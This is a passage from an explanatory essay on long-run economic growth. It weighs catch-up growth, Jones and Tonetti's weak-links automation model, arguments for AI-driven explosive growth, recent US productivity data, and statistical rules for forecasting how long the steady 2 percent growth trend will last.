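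Catch-up usually stopped short of American income. Pueyo's *Playing Catch-Up with the US* estimates that Japan settled at around 70 percent of it, and Noahpinion's *Is China's catch-up growth over?* puts the figure at about 75 percent. South Korean income is within 2 percent of Japan's in the latest figures of the *List of regions by past GDP (PPP) per capita*. The formula can allow for this by having the country approach its own ceiling instead of the frontier. If the ceiling is 75 percent of frontier income, the country that starts at one fifth of frontier income and closes 5 percent of the gap to that ceiling each year initially grows by 8.6 percent a year instead of 10.

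Forecasts for China depend heavily on how far its catch-up can go. In the main projection of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, Chinese TFP stays near its present 44 percent of the American level, and income per person reaches only 38 percent by 2100. That projection assumes China is as far through its catch-up as its neighbours were 28 years after reaching the same starting income. But China's relative TFP in 2023 only matched the level at which its neighbours had begun. If China repeats their TFP growth from that point, its income per person reaches 75 percent of the American level by 2100.

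Rapid growth also tends to stop even in countries far from the frontier. Pritchett and Summers found 28 episodes of growth above 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, barely above the eight-year minimum their method allows, and median growth in the next episode was 2.1 percent a year. Only two episodes ended with a further acceleration, in South Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991. Brazil grew 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, then not at all for 22 years.

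On average, about 30 percent of the gap between a country's growth rate and the world average carries over from one decade to the next. If the world average is 2 percent, a country that has grown 8 percent a year should expect 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8 percent. Pritchett and Summers call this regression to the mean. It suggests that fast growth depends partly on distance from the frontier and partly on conditions that rarely last, such as political arrangements that investors trust.

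A country's growth rate predicts a slowdown better than its income does. Barry Eichengreen, Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin found that slowdowns cluster at incomes of about $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000 in 2005 dollars, and Noahpinion observes that China's growth fell from about 10 to 7 percent near the lower range. But Pritchett and Summers estimate that a country with China's 2011 income and only an average growth rate had a 4.5 percent chance of being near a sharp slowdown in a given year. With China's actual growth rate, the chance was 14.4 percent. Raising income to the level where slowdowns were most likely added only about one percentage point.

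After their fast episodes, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan kept the higher incomes they had gained and still grew by 3 to 5 percent a year, well above the median of 2.1 percent. Their growth slowed partly because it is measured in percentages. Taiwan's total factor productivity, for example, rose by nearly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth fell as its level rose.

### A shortage of new ideas

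East Asia's rapid growth shows that the time needed to build factories and train people did not limit growth at the frontier to 2 percent. In Young's figures, the capital stock outside farming grew 13.7 percent a year in South Korea from 1966 to 1990, enough to double about every five years. The number of manufacturing workers grew 6.3 percent a year over the same period, and output per manufacturing worker grew 7.8 percent a year. Firms found sites, installed equipment, hired people who had never worked in a factory, and reorganised as they expanded.

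American firms have better access to finance and more experienced managers than South Korean firms had in 1966, but they lack a large stock of proven methods much better than the ones they already use. The most natural inference is that the supply of new ideas limits frontier growth, and that this supply grows slowly because research runs into diminishing returns. If useful ideas arrived much faster, frontier growth could rise well above 2 percent before limits on investment and training held it back.

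But the headline rates overstate how quickly an economy can absorb new methods, because part of the growth in income per person came from putting more people to work. Output per worker in Young's four economies grew by 4 to 5.7 percent a year, which is two or three times the frontier rate, rather than the five times that growth of 10 percent would imply.

### Copying is easier than inventing

A country that copies also avoids most of the trial and error. Jones and Romer give the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salt, minerals and a little sugar that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Teaching the recipe is far easier than having each person rediscover it. American manufacturers took decades to work out how to arrange a factory around electric motors, but later builders could copy the finished layout. Even if inventions came faster, frontier firms would still have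 to find out which uses are profitable, which designs fail, and how to reorganise around the ones that work.

Catch-up economies had other advantages that the frontier lacks. They could import machines that their own industries could not yet make, and they had little old equipment to abandon. South Korea's record therefore shows how fast an economy can adopt methods that others have tested, which is probably faster than any economy can develop and adopt untested ones.

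Catch-up growth also offers no example of explosive growth, meaning growth above 30 percent a year. Trinidad and Tobago had the fastest of the 28 episodes, growing 9.8 percent a year from 2002 to 2010. To grow 30 percent a year, a country with one fifth of frontier income would have to close about 17 percent of the gap each year, more than three times as fast as Japan did.

If ideas were the only constraint, countries further behind should have grown much faster, because they had more to copy. China's gap with the frontier in 1978, measured in logarithms, was about twice Japan's in 1950. If China had closed 5 percent of its gap each year, as Japan did, it would have started out growing about 20 percent a year. It actually grew 7.6 percent a year from 1977 to 1991, more slowly than Japan had in the 1960s. China's institutions may explain some of the shortfall, but no country with a similar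 backlog has sustained growth much above 10 percent either. This suggests that something other than the supply of ideas limits growth to around that rate.

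## Will AI be absorbed into the trend?

Artificial intelligence may, like electricity and the computer, only keep growth near 2 percent for a few more decades. But if machines can do the work of both producers and inventors, AI could restore the feedback loop in which higher output led to more ideas, which ended when birth rates fell. Economists on both sides accept that AI is improving quickly, but they disagree about how much of production will still depend on people, and for how long.

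### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, brittle enough to leak, and perfect engines would not have saved it. Michael Kremer, whose population model explains the old acceleration, used this example in a 1993 theory of production. Economists now use "weak links" to mean essential tasks that limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

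Charles Jones's favourite example is the computer. A desktop has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet, as he observes, nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if some tasks became free and unlimited. If those tasks now earn a share s of national income, output is multiplied by

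(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software earns about 2 percent of American GDP. Labour earns two thirds, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, or anything a person could do remotely with a computer. The table shows how much GDP would rise if each of these were free.

| Elasticity σ | Free software | Free cognitive work |
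|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ is 1 or more, the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower than those estimates, which also include firms moving tasks from workers to machines.

If cheap computing could easily replace other things, people would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price collapsed. The share of business income that pays for computers did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that the tasks computers already do are poor substitutes for other tasks. It is weaker evidence about machines that take over new tasks, because the share was zero before computers existed and must have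 risen while they were taking over calculation and record-keeping.

The 19 percent figure for free cognitive work is probably too low for a similar reason. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the office workers replaced by AI did no other work. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the current staff, the same model with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of 48 percent. If the capital stock then grew in line with output, GDP would end up about 2.7 times as high. The retraining and building would take decades.

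### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti have changed their numbers several times. In version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, they still warn that the numbers may change again.

In their model, production needs a fixed list of tasks, and a firm gives each task to workers or machines, whichever cost less. A firm automates a task at the moment when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This leads to a simple equation:

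TFP growth = b + (capital's share of income) × m

Here b is the growth that would occur anyway, from people getting better at their tasks and from sources such as better products, and m is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

To estimate m, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Its estimates put the share of tasks done by machines in American private business at 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

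Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes labour more effective. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, to the annual growth of labour's effectiveness. That growth was only 2.3 percent a year in the data, so b, the rate at which people improve at a given task, is about −0.1 percent a year. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so m, the same rate for machines, must be about 3.6 percent a year. Almost all TFP growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people.

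Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would have added little to growth. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower.

This share is 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and 134 percent with σ at 0.5, which would mean that TFP fell. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's account of past automation. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimate of m drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They plan to repeat the queries many times to measure the error. The exercise also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines even if firms could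 not put them to new uses.

The estimates were quite different in earlier versions. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, rather than 3. A summary from the same month, in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation.

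If this result is even roughly right, automation produced most productivity growth during 70 years of steady growth. In that case, AI's ability to automate work is not in itself a reason to expect faster growth. For growth to speed up, AI would have to automate tasks faster than earlier machines did.

### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a research sector. New ideas improve machines and workers, the improved machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume ideas get harder to find, with the same φ of −2 that gives such low growth in the semi-endogenous model.

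If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. The simulated paths look the same for about 75 years whether or not machines will eventually be able to do everything.

Growth in the two scenarios diverges only in the distant future. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If a few tasks always need people, growth falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Making 95 percent of tasks free and leaving the rest to people would multiply output by only about 3.6.

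In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where m is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May, Jones presented updated simulations in which growth was faster in this case and barely changed in the private-business case.

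A single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi), determines whether growth eventually explodes when the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. They give a rough formula:

Φ ≈ (improvement of workers + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

For private business, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. For the computer industry, with an automation rate of 4 percent, it is about 2. An automation rate of 1.75 percent would put private business exactly on the boundary of 1, and an estimate based on a chatbot's reading of history is too imprecise to distinguish 1.75 from 1.7. The boundary matters little for this century, however, because with Φ at 1.1 and initial growth of 2 percent, another approximation in the paper puts infinite income 500 years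 away.

### The speed of automation

In the same model, when capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows by about 0.5 percent plus the automation rate divided by 0.7. For explosive growth of 30 percent, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, instead of 1.7 percent. At that rate, people's share of tasks would fall from 19 percent to 2 or 3 percent in ten years.

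Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts something close to that. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The data in that paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth depends on. After that, the weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour.

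This is a fair criticism of a forecast based on past automation. ChatGPT's history implies a steady rate, between 1.6 and 1.9 percent a year in each of the three periods since 1950, and a jump that has only just begun would not show up in it. But the blogger's date for general-purpose robots comes mainly from extrapolating results on cognitive tests to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's research agency held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Another is radiology, where the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more of them, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job.

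Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all machines together, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI cannot specifically speed up its own improvement. Finally, it assumes that AI won't change how well research works, although AI may help scientists search old results and choose better experiments.

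The point about aiming research is the most important, because automating weak links earns high returns. Employers have long had this incentive to automate building work and care for the elderly, but these jobs remained among the hardest to automate because the technology was lacking. If AI supplies that technology, the old automation rate is a poor guide to the future one. Coey concedes that extensions like these are much easier to suggest than to build.

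### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom Jones and Tonetti cite among those who think growth could explode, start from the premise that AI can do nearly all human work. Companies could then build workers the way they build other equipment. Suppose a machine costs $60,000 and does $60,000 worth of work a year after running costs. Owners who reinvested everything could double the number of machines every year, while the human workforce takes decades to double. More workers would also mean more inventors, which would bring back the old feedback.

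The example fails if the machines' output loses value as their number grows, which would happen if people still had to do some essential tasks. Land, energy and chip factories could also run short, and governments could restrict the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu think most of these objections are unlikely to be decisive, but they do not think anyone should be highly confident of explosive growth.

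Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not be enough, as in Charles Jones's model.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. Better software, for example, can speed up research on chips, and better chips can run more software. Alongside this technological feedback loop is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

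In a simplified version with one sector, the outcome depends on which sector is chosen. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up only if a 1 percent increase in research eventually improves the technology by more than 1 percent. For the American economy as a whole, the improvement has been about 0.4 percent, so at that rate progress would slow. For computer chips it has been about 5 percent, because chip density grew 35 percent a year while research effort grew about 7 percent. In a field like that, progress would keep accelerating.

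In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinite output within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

That condition is also the main weakness of the six-year figure as a forecast. A runaway improvement in software would at first resemble Jones's free software, which adds at most 2 percent to GDP if σ is one half or less. To add more, the software would have to take over work that people now do, including physical work, which would require building robots. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines do everything, so the two models differ mainly over how long it will take to automate the last human tasks.

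### Faster research and ordinary output

AI already does a growing share of research. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and models that help researchers make discoveries. Coey describes AI in software engineering as close to a digital worker. If research drives long-run growth, it may seem odd that growth has not sped up.

Jones attributes about 1 percentage point of annual growth in American income to new ideas. If AI raised the flow of useful ideas by half, and firms could use them immediately, growth would rise by half a percentage point. After three years, income would be about 1.5 percent higher than otherwise, which is about as much as TFP growth commonly changes from one year to the next.

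Firms cannot use new ideas immediately. A predicted protein shape can lead to a medicine only after laboratory work and years of clinical trials, and AI has done little to shorten the time it takes to see whether patients recover. A mathematical proof has no market price, so it adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses it to make something. Research also has weak links, steps that AI does not speed up much, and the faster AI does the other steps, the more the slow ones determine the pace.

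Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth over the next decade differ widely. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculate 0.7 points. An increase of 0.7 points would be large, since TFP growth during the computer boom was only about 1.2 points above its earlier pace.

Slow output growth so far is therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration. People who expect an explosion cannot count it in their favour either, because we would also expect slow growth if AI were another ordinary general-purpose technology. The data do show that the economy as a whole has not been behaving like the computer industry, since growth in that simulation was already above 4 percent in 2020.

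### Spending on AI and gains from using it

US output per hour in nonfarm business rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the long-run average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

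Quarterly productivity growth rates vary too much to show a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release put the second quarter at 1.4 percent. The Bureau reports 5.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025, revised upward because it lowered its figures for hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 onward and left output unchanged. That revision and the strong fourth quarter raised average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

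AI is easier to see in GDP, mostly because companies are spending so much on it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent. Investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4 percent and in software at 9.6 percent. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI.

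Spending of this kind raises GDP when companies build the equipment, even if it never makes anyone more productive. Imports reduce the effect, because GDP includes only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP rises by only $40 billion. Much of the recent spending went on imports, which is why Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes the net contribution of AI investment as modest. Growth was faster in the third quarter than in the second mainly because firms added to their stocks of unsold goods.

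AI investment also displaces other investment. Builders in many parts of the country are short of workers, and Baker notes that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, likewise attributes some of the fall in home building to data centres.

Gains from using AI should appear as higher output from the same workers and equipment. Growth accounting would record these gains mainly as total factor productivity, which grew 0.8 percent in 2025, slower than its average since 1950. Comparing industries that use AI heavily with the rest, as Kevin Stiroh did for computers, would provide better evidence of these gains than another quarter of strong GDP growth.

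Computers are getting more expensive, unlike in the 1990s. According to Baker, the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Chip production has become a bottleneck in the spread of AI. If these prices stay high, businesses outside the AI industry will adopt the technology more slowly, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

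## How much the steady century should count in a forecast

A fact favours one account over another only if it was more likely under the first. If a century of steady growth had an 80 percent chance under one account and a 40 percent chance under a rival, observing it doubles the odds of the first account relative to the rival. If it had an 80 percent chance under both, the odds do not change, however long the growth lasted.

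### What each reading predicted

The hypothesis that growth never stopped accelerating does very badly on this test. If a frontier economy growing 2 percent a year in 1900 had seen its growth rate rise with income as steeply as Roodman's curve has it rise with world output, growth would have reached 4.4 percent by 1950, and income would have become infinite in about 1991. Von Foerster's population curve also failed because population growth has slowed since 1968, as Open Philanthropy recounted.

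Steady growth since the 1870s no longer conflicts with growth models once they include the fall in birth rates. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models with diminishing returns to the search for ideas gave no reason to expect growth to rise after 1880.

The table starts with equal weights on the four readings and the uncorrected curve. It then adjusts each weight according to how likely steady frontier growth since 1900 would have been if that account were true. Those probabilities are illustrative guesses.

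| Account | Chance it gave to steady growth | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two percent is the normal pace | 90% | 20% | 32% |
| One mode in a sequence | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| Acceleration stalled by falling birth rates | 60% | 20% | 21% |
| One-time gains that are ending | 50% | 20% | 18% |
| Uncorrected hyperbola | 1% | 20% | 0.4% |

The normal-pace view scores highest because it makes the most precise prediction. The growth-mode view scores slightly lower because a new mode could have begun at any time. Hanson's preferred version of it deserves a lower score because, as Davidson notes, it predicts that world growth will rise to about 12 percent a year even without a new mode. On the other two readings, the steady growth was partly luck, because population, schooling and research happened to grow at rates that added up to a nearly constant total.

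Other guesses lead to similar results. If steady growth had only a 25 percent chance under the one-time-gains reading, that reading would still keep a tenth of the weight. The last two readings also share a model of research, so they are not really competing explanations, and the exact weights mean little. A century of steady growth almost rules out the uncorrected hyperbola but does little to distinguish between the other accounts.

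### A forecast from age alone

A forecaster who distrusts all of these theories can still use the age of the trend. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, proposed a rule for this. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

T/(T + t)

After 150 years of steady growth, the chance of at least 50 more is 150/200, or 75 percent. That leaves a 25 percent chance of a change within 50 years.

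The argument is that we have no reason to think we live at a special moment in the trend, so there is a 75 percent chance that we are in its first three quarters. In that case, the trend, now about 150 years old, will last at least 50 more years. The same logic gives a 95 percent chance that it will last between 4 and 5,850 more years. The range is this wide because the argument uses so little information.

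Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this argument works only for somebody who does not know the trend's age. Once we know it, the answer depends on how long such trends usually last. If they all lasted 160 years, a trend aged 150 would have ten years left. The rule is correct only if the chance that a trend lasts beyond a given age is inversely proportional to that age, so that half of the trends that reach 150 years also reach 300. The chance that a trend ends in any one year is then one divided by its age, or about 0.7 percent for the growth trend now.

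In 1999 Caves tested Gott's rule, which gives every dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. He picked six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves later confirmed that he would have won all six bets.

Caves recommends the rule only where nobody can identify a natural time scale. A dog's normal lifespan is one such scale, and economic growth probably has several. Schooling has levelled off, and the United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s. Both are reasons to estimate a higher chance of a change this century than the rule gives.

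The answer also depends on when the count begins. These figures run from 2026.

| Steady growth since | Chance of change within 50 years | Chance of change by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 18% | 25% |
| 1870 | 24% | 32% |
| 1900 | 28% | 37% |
| 1933 | 35% | 44% |

Starting the record in 1800 is hard to defend, because growth was still speeding up then. Starting in 1933 makes sense if one accepts the break that Philippon finds in American productivity.

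Past growth modes are an even less stable guide, because the forecast depends on how we measure a mode's age. Farming was the main mode for more than six thousand years, so industry looks very young in years. In Hanson's simpler model, though, foraging and farming each lasted between seven and nine doublings of world output. Output has doubled a little more than six times since 1903, when industry became the largest mode in that model. At the recent pace, industry would match the earlier modes' doublings between the late 2040s and about 2070. Judging by foraging and farming, a change within 50 years is very unlikely if we measure age in years, but more likely than not if we measure it in doublings.

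None of these calculations shows whether growth would rise or fall, because a fall to 1 percent would end the trend just as much as a rise to 10 percent.

### Davidson's argument from ignorance

Davidson starts from the same lack of knowledge but looks at a longer record. The growth rate has risen enormously over ten thousand years, and a forecaster may reasonably doubt every explanation of why it rose and then held steady. But ruling out another large rise would mean rejecting every theory that makes one plausible, which is hard to justify when so uncertain.

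The argument also applies to people who think growth has changed speed only once, because being unable to imagine what would cause another change is a poor reason to rule it out. Davidson thinks the hyperbola's poor fit to some periods may justify being unsure whether explosive growth will come, rather than confident that it will, but does not justify being confident that it will not.

Our uncertainty about future growth allows for a slowdown just as much as an acceleration. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) also estimates at least a 25 percent chance that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

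The main reply is that growth stayed steady even as major new technologies arrived. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one side argues that because growth has accelerated before, there is some chance it will again. The other answers that electricity, the chemical revolution and the computer each transformed the material world, yet American growth stayed at around 2 percent.

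The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls Davidson's report useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that even another century of ordinary world growth could not be more of the same, because there are not enough resources. At 3.5 percent a year, world output would grow 31-fold in a century. Resource limits are a fair warning about explosive growth, but they apply to steady growth as well.

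Davidson puts little weight on pure ignorance. If AI that can replace workers does not arrive, he gives explosive growth by 2100 a 2 percent chance, though he thinks 5 to 10 percent would also be reasonable.

### When the forecast depends on a technology

Suppose growth will speed up only if machines can do nearly all human work. No such machines existed between 1870 and 2000, so growth would have been steady in those years whether the machines would eventually multiply it by ten or leave it unchanged. The steady record is therefore not evidence for one possibility over the other, and a forecast has to be based on how likely the machines are and how they would affect growth.

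Davidson gives a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a top worker could do remotely. If it can, he gives an 80 percent chance that such AI tends to produce explosive growth, and a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying the three gives 27 percent. He adds one point for explosive growth from some other cause and rounds the total to 30 percent.

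This result depends heavily on the first number, which dates from 2021, and hardly at all on the length of the steady period. A forecaster who raises that number to 90 percent because of later progress in AI, and leaves the other inputs unchanged, gets 54 percent.

Roodman uses the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's distinction between an inside view, which relies on the details of a case, and an outside view, which relies on how often similar things have happened. The outside view is useful here to the extent that AI resembles earlier technologies. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an event has failed to happen in n trials and we know nothing else, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Counting electricity, chemicals and computers as three failures to raise the growth rate gives AI a one in five chance of raising it. If AI can do nearly all human work, however,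 those three technologies are poor comparisons, and the estimate should depend mostly on how the machines would affect production and research.

### How soon a change would show

A change in the underlying growth rate could go unnoticed for decades because growth varies so much from year to year. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of s, the average over n years has a standard error of s/√n, which is how much the average typically differs from the underlying rate by chance.

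Suppose s is 2.3 percentage points. This is an assumption, but a plausible one for peacetime. It is higher than the 1.5 points for post-war American TFP growth, and it should be lower than the figure for a period that includes the Depression and two world wars. To separate 3 percent growth from 2 percent, the gap of 1 point should be at least two standard errors:

1 = 2 × 2.3/√n

So √n is 4.6 and n is about 21 years. The table gives n for other growth rates and for a more volatile economy, rounded up to whole years.

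| New growth rate | Years needed, s = 2.3 | Years needed, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% or 2.5% | 85 | 256 |
| 1% or 3% | 22 | 64 |
| 4% | 6 | 16 |
| 5% | 3 | 8 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

These are minimum times. After 21 years of true 3 percent growth, there would still be about a 50 percent chance that the measured average fell short of the threshold. An 80 percent chance of detecting the change would take a little over 40 years. A jump to 10 percent would show almost immediately, though ruling out a war boom or a rebound from a slump would take another year or two.

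The same arithmetic weakens the evidence for the 2 percent rule. *The 2% per capita growth rule* suggests that economists came up with the rule around 1990. If so, only the years since then are a fair test of it, and 35 years of data fix the average only to within about 0.8 percentage points either way. Frontier growth could have settled at 1.5 percent in 2005, and no one could show it yet.

### What would favour each reading

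Since steady growth barely separates the readings, the most useful observations are ones on which they disagree.

| Reading | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Normal pace | Growth stays near 2 percent for decades after schooling, population and the research workforce stop growing |
| One mode in a sequence | Growth jumps, then holds steady at a much higher rate |
| Stalled acceleration | Growth keeps rising as machines take over production and research |
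| One-time gains | Growth falls towards 1 percent or less as the research workforce grows more slowly |

It would take at least two decades to tell the first and last rows apart, and AI makes this harder. If growth stays at 2 percent while machines do more of the research, the normal-pace view could be right, or AI could be making up for gains that have ended. Data on how much research people and machines each do would help more than another decade of GDP figures.

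The middle rows predict the same thing at first. They differ only later, when growth either levels off or keeps climbing.

Signs of an acceleration might appear before growth itself changes. Davidson describes seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus ran on American data up to 2014, using measures such as wages, productivity, capital's share of income and the price of capital. Five suggested that the economy was not heading towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it would get there only around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not to change his forecast for the second half of the century. He expects figures on machine learning to give earlier warning than figures for the whole economy.
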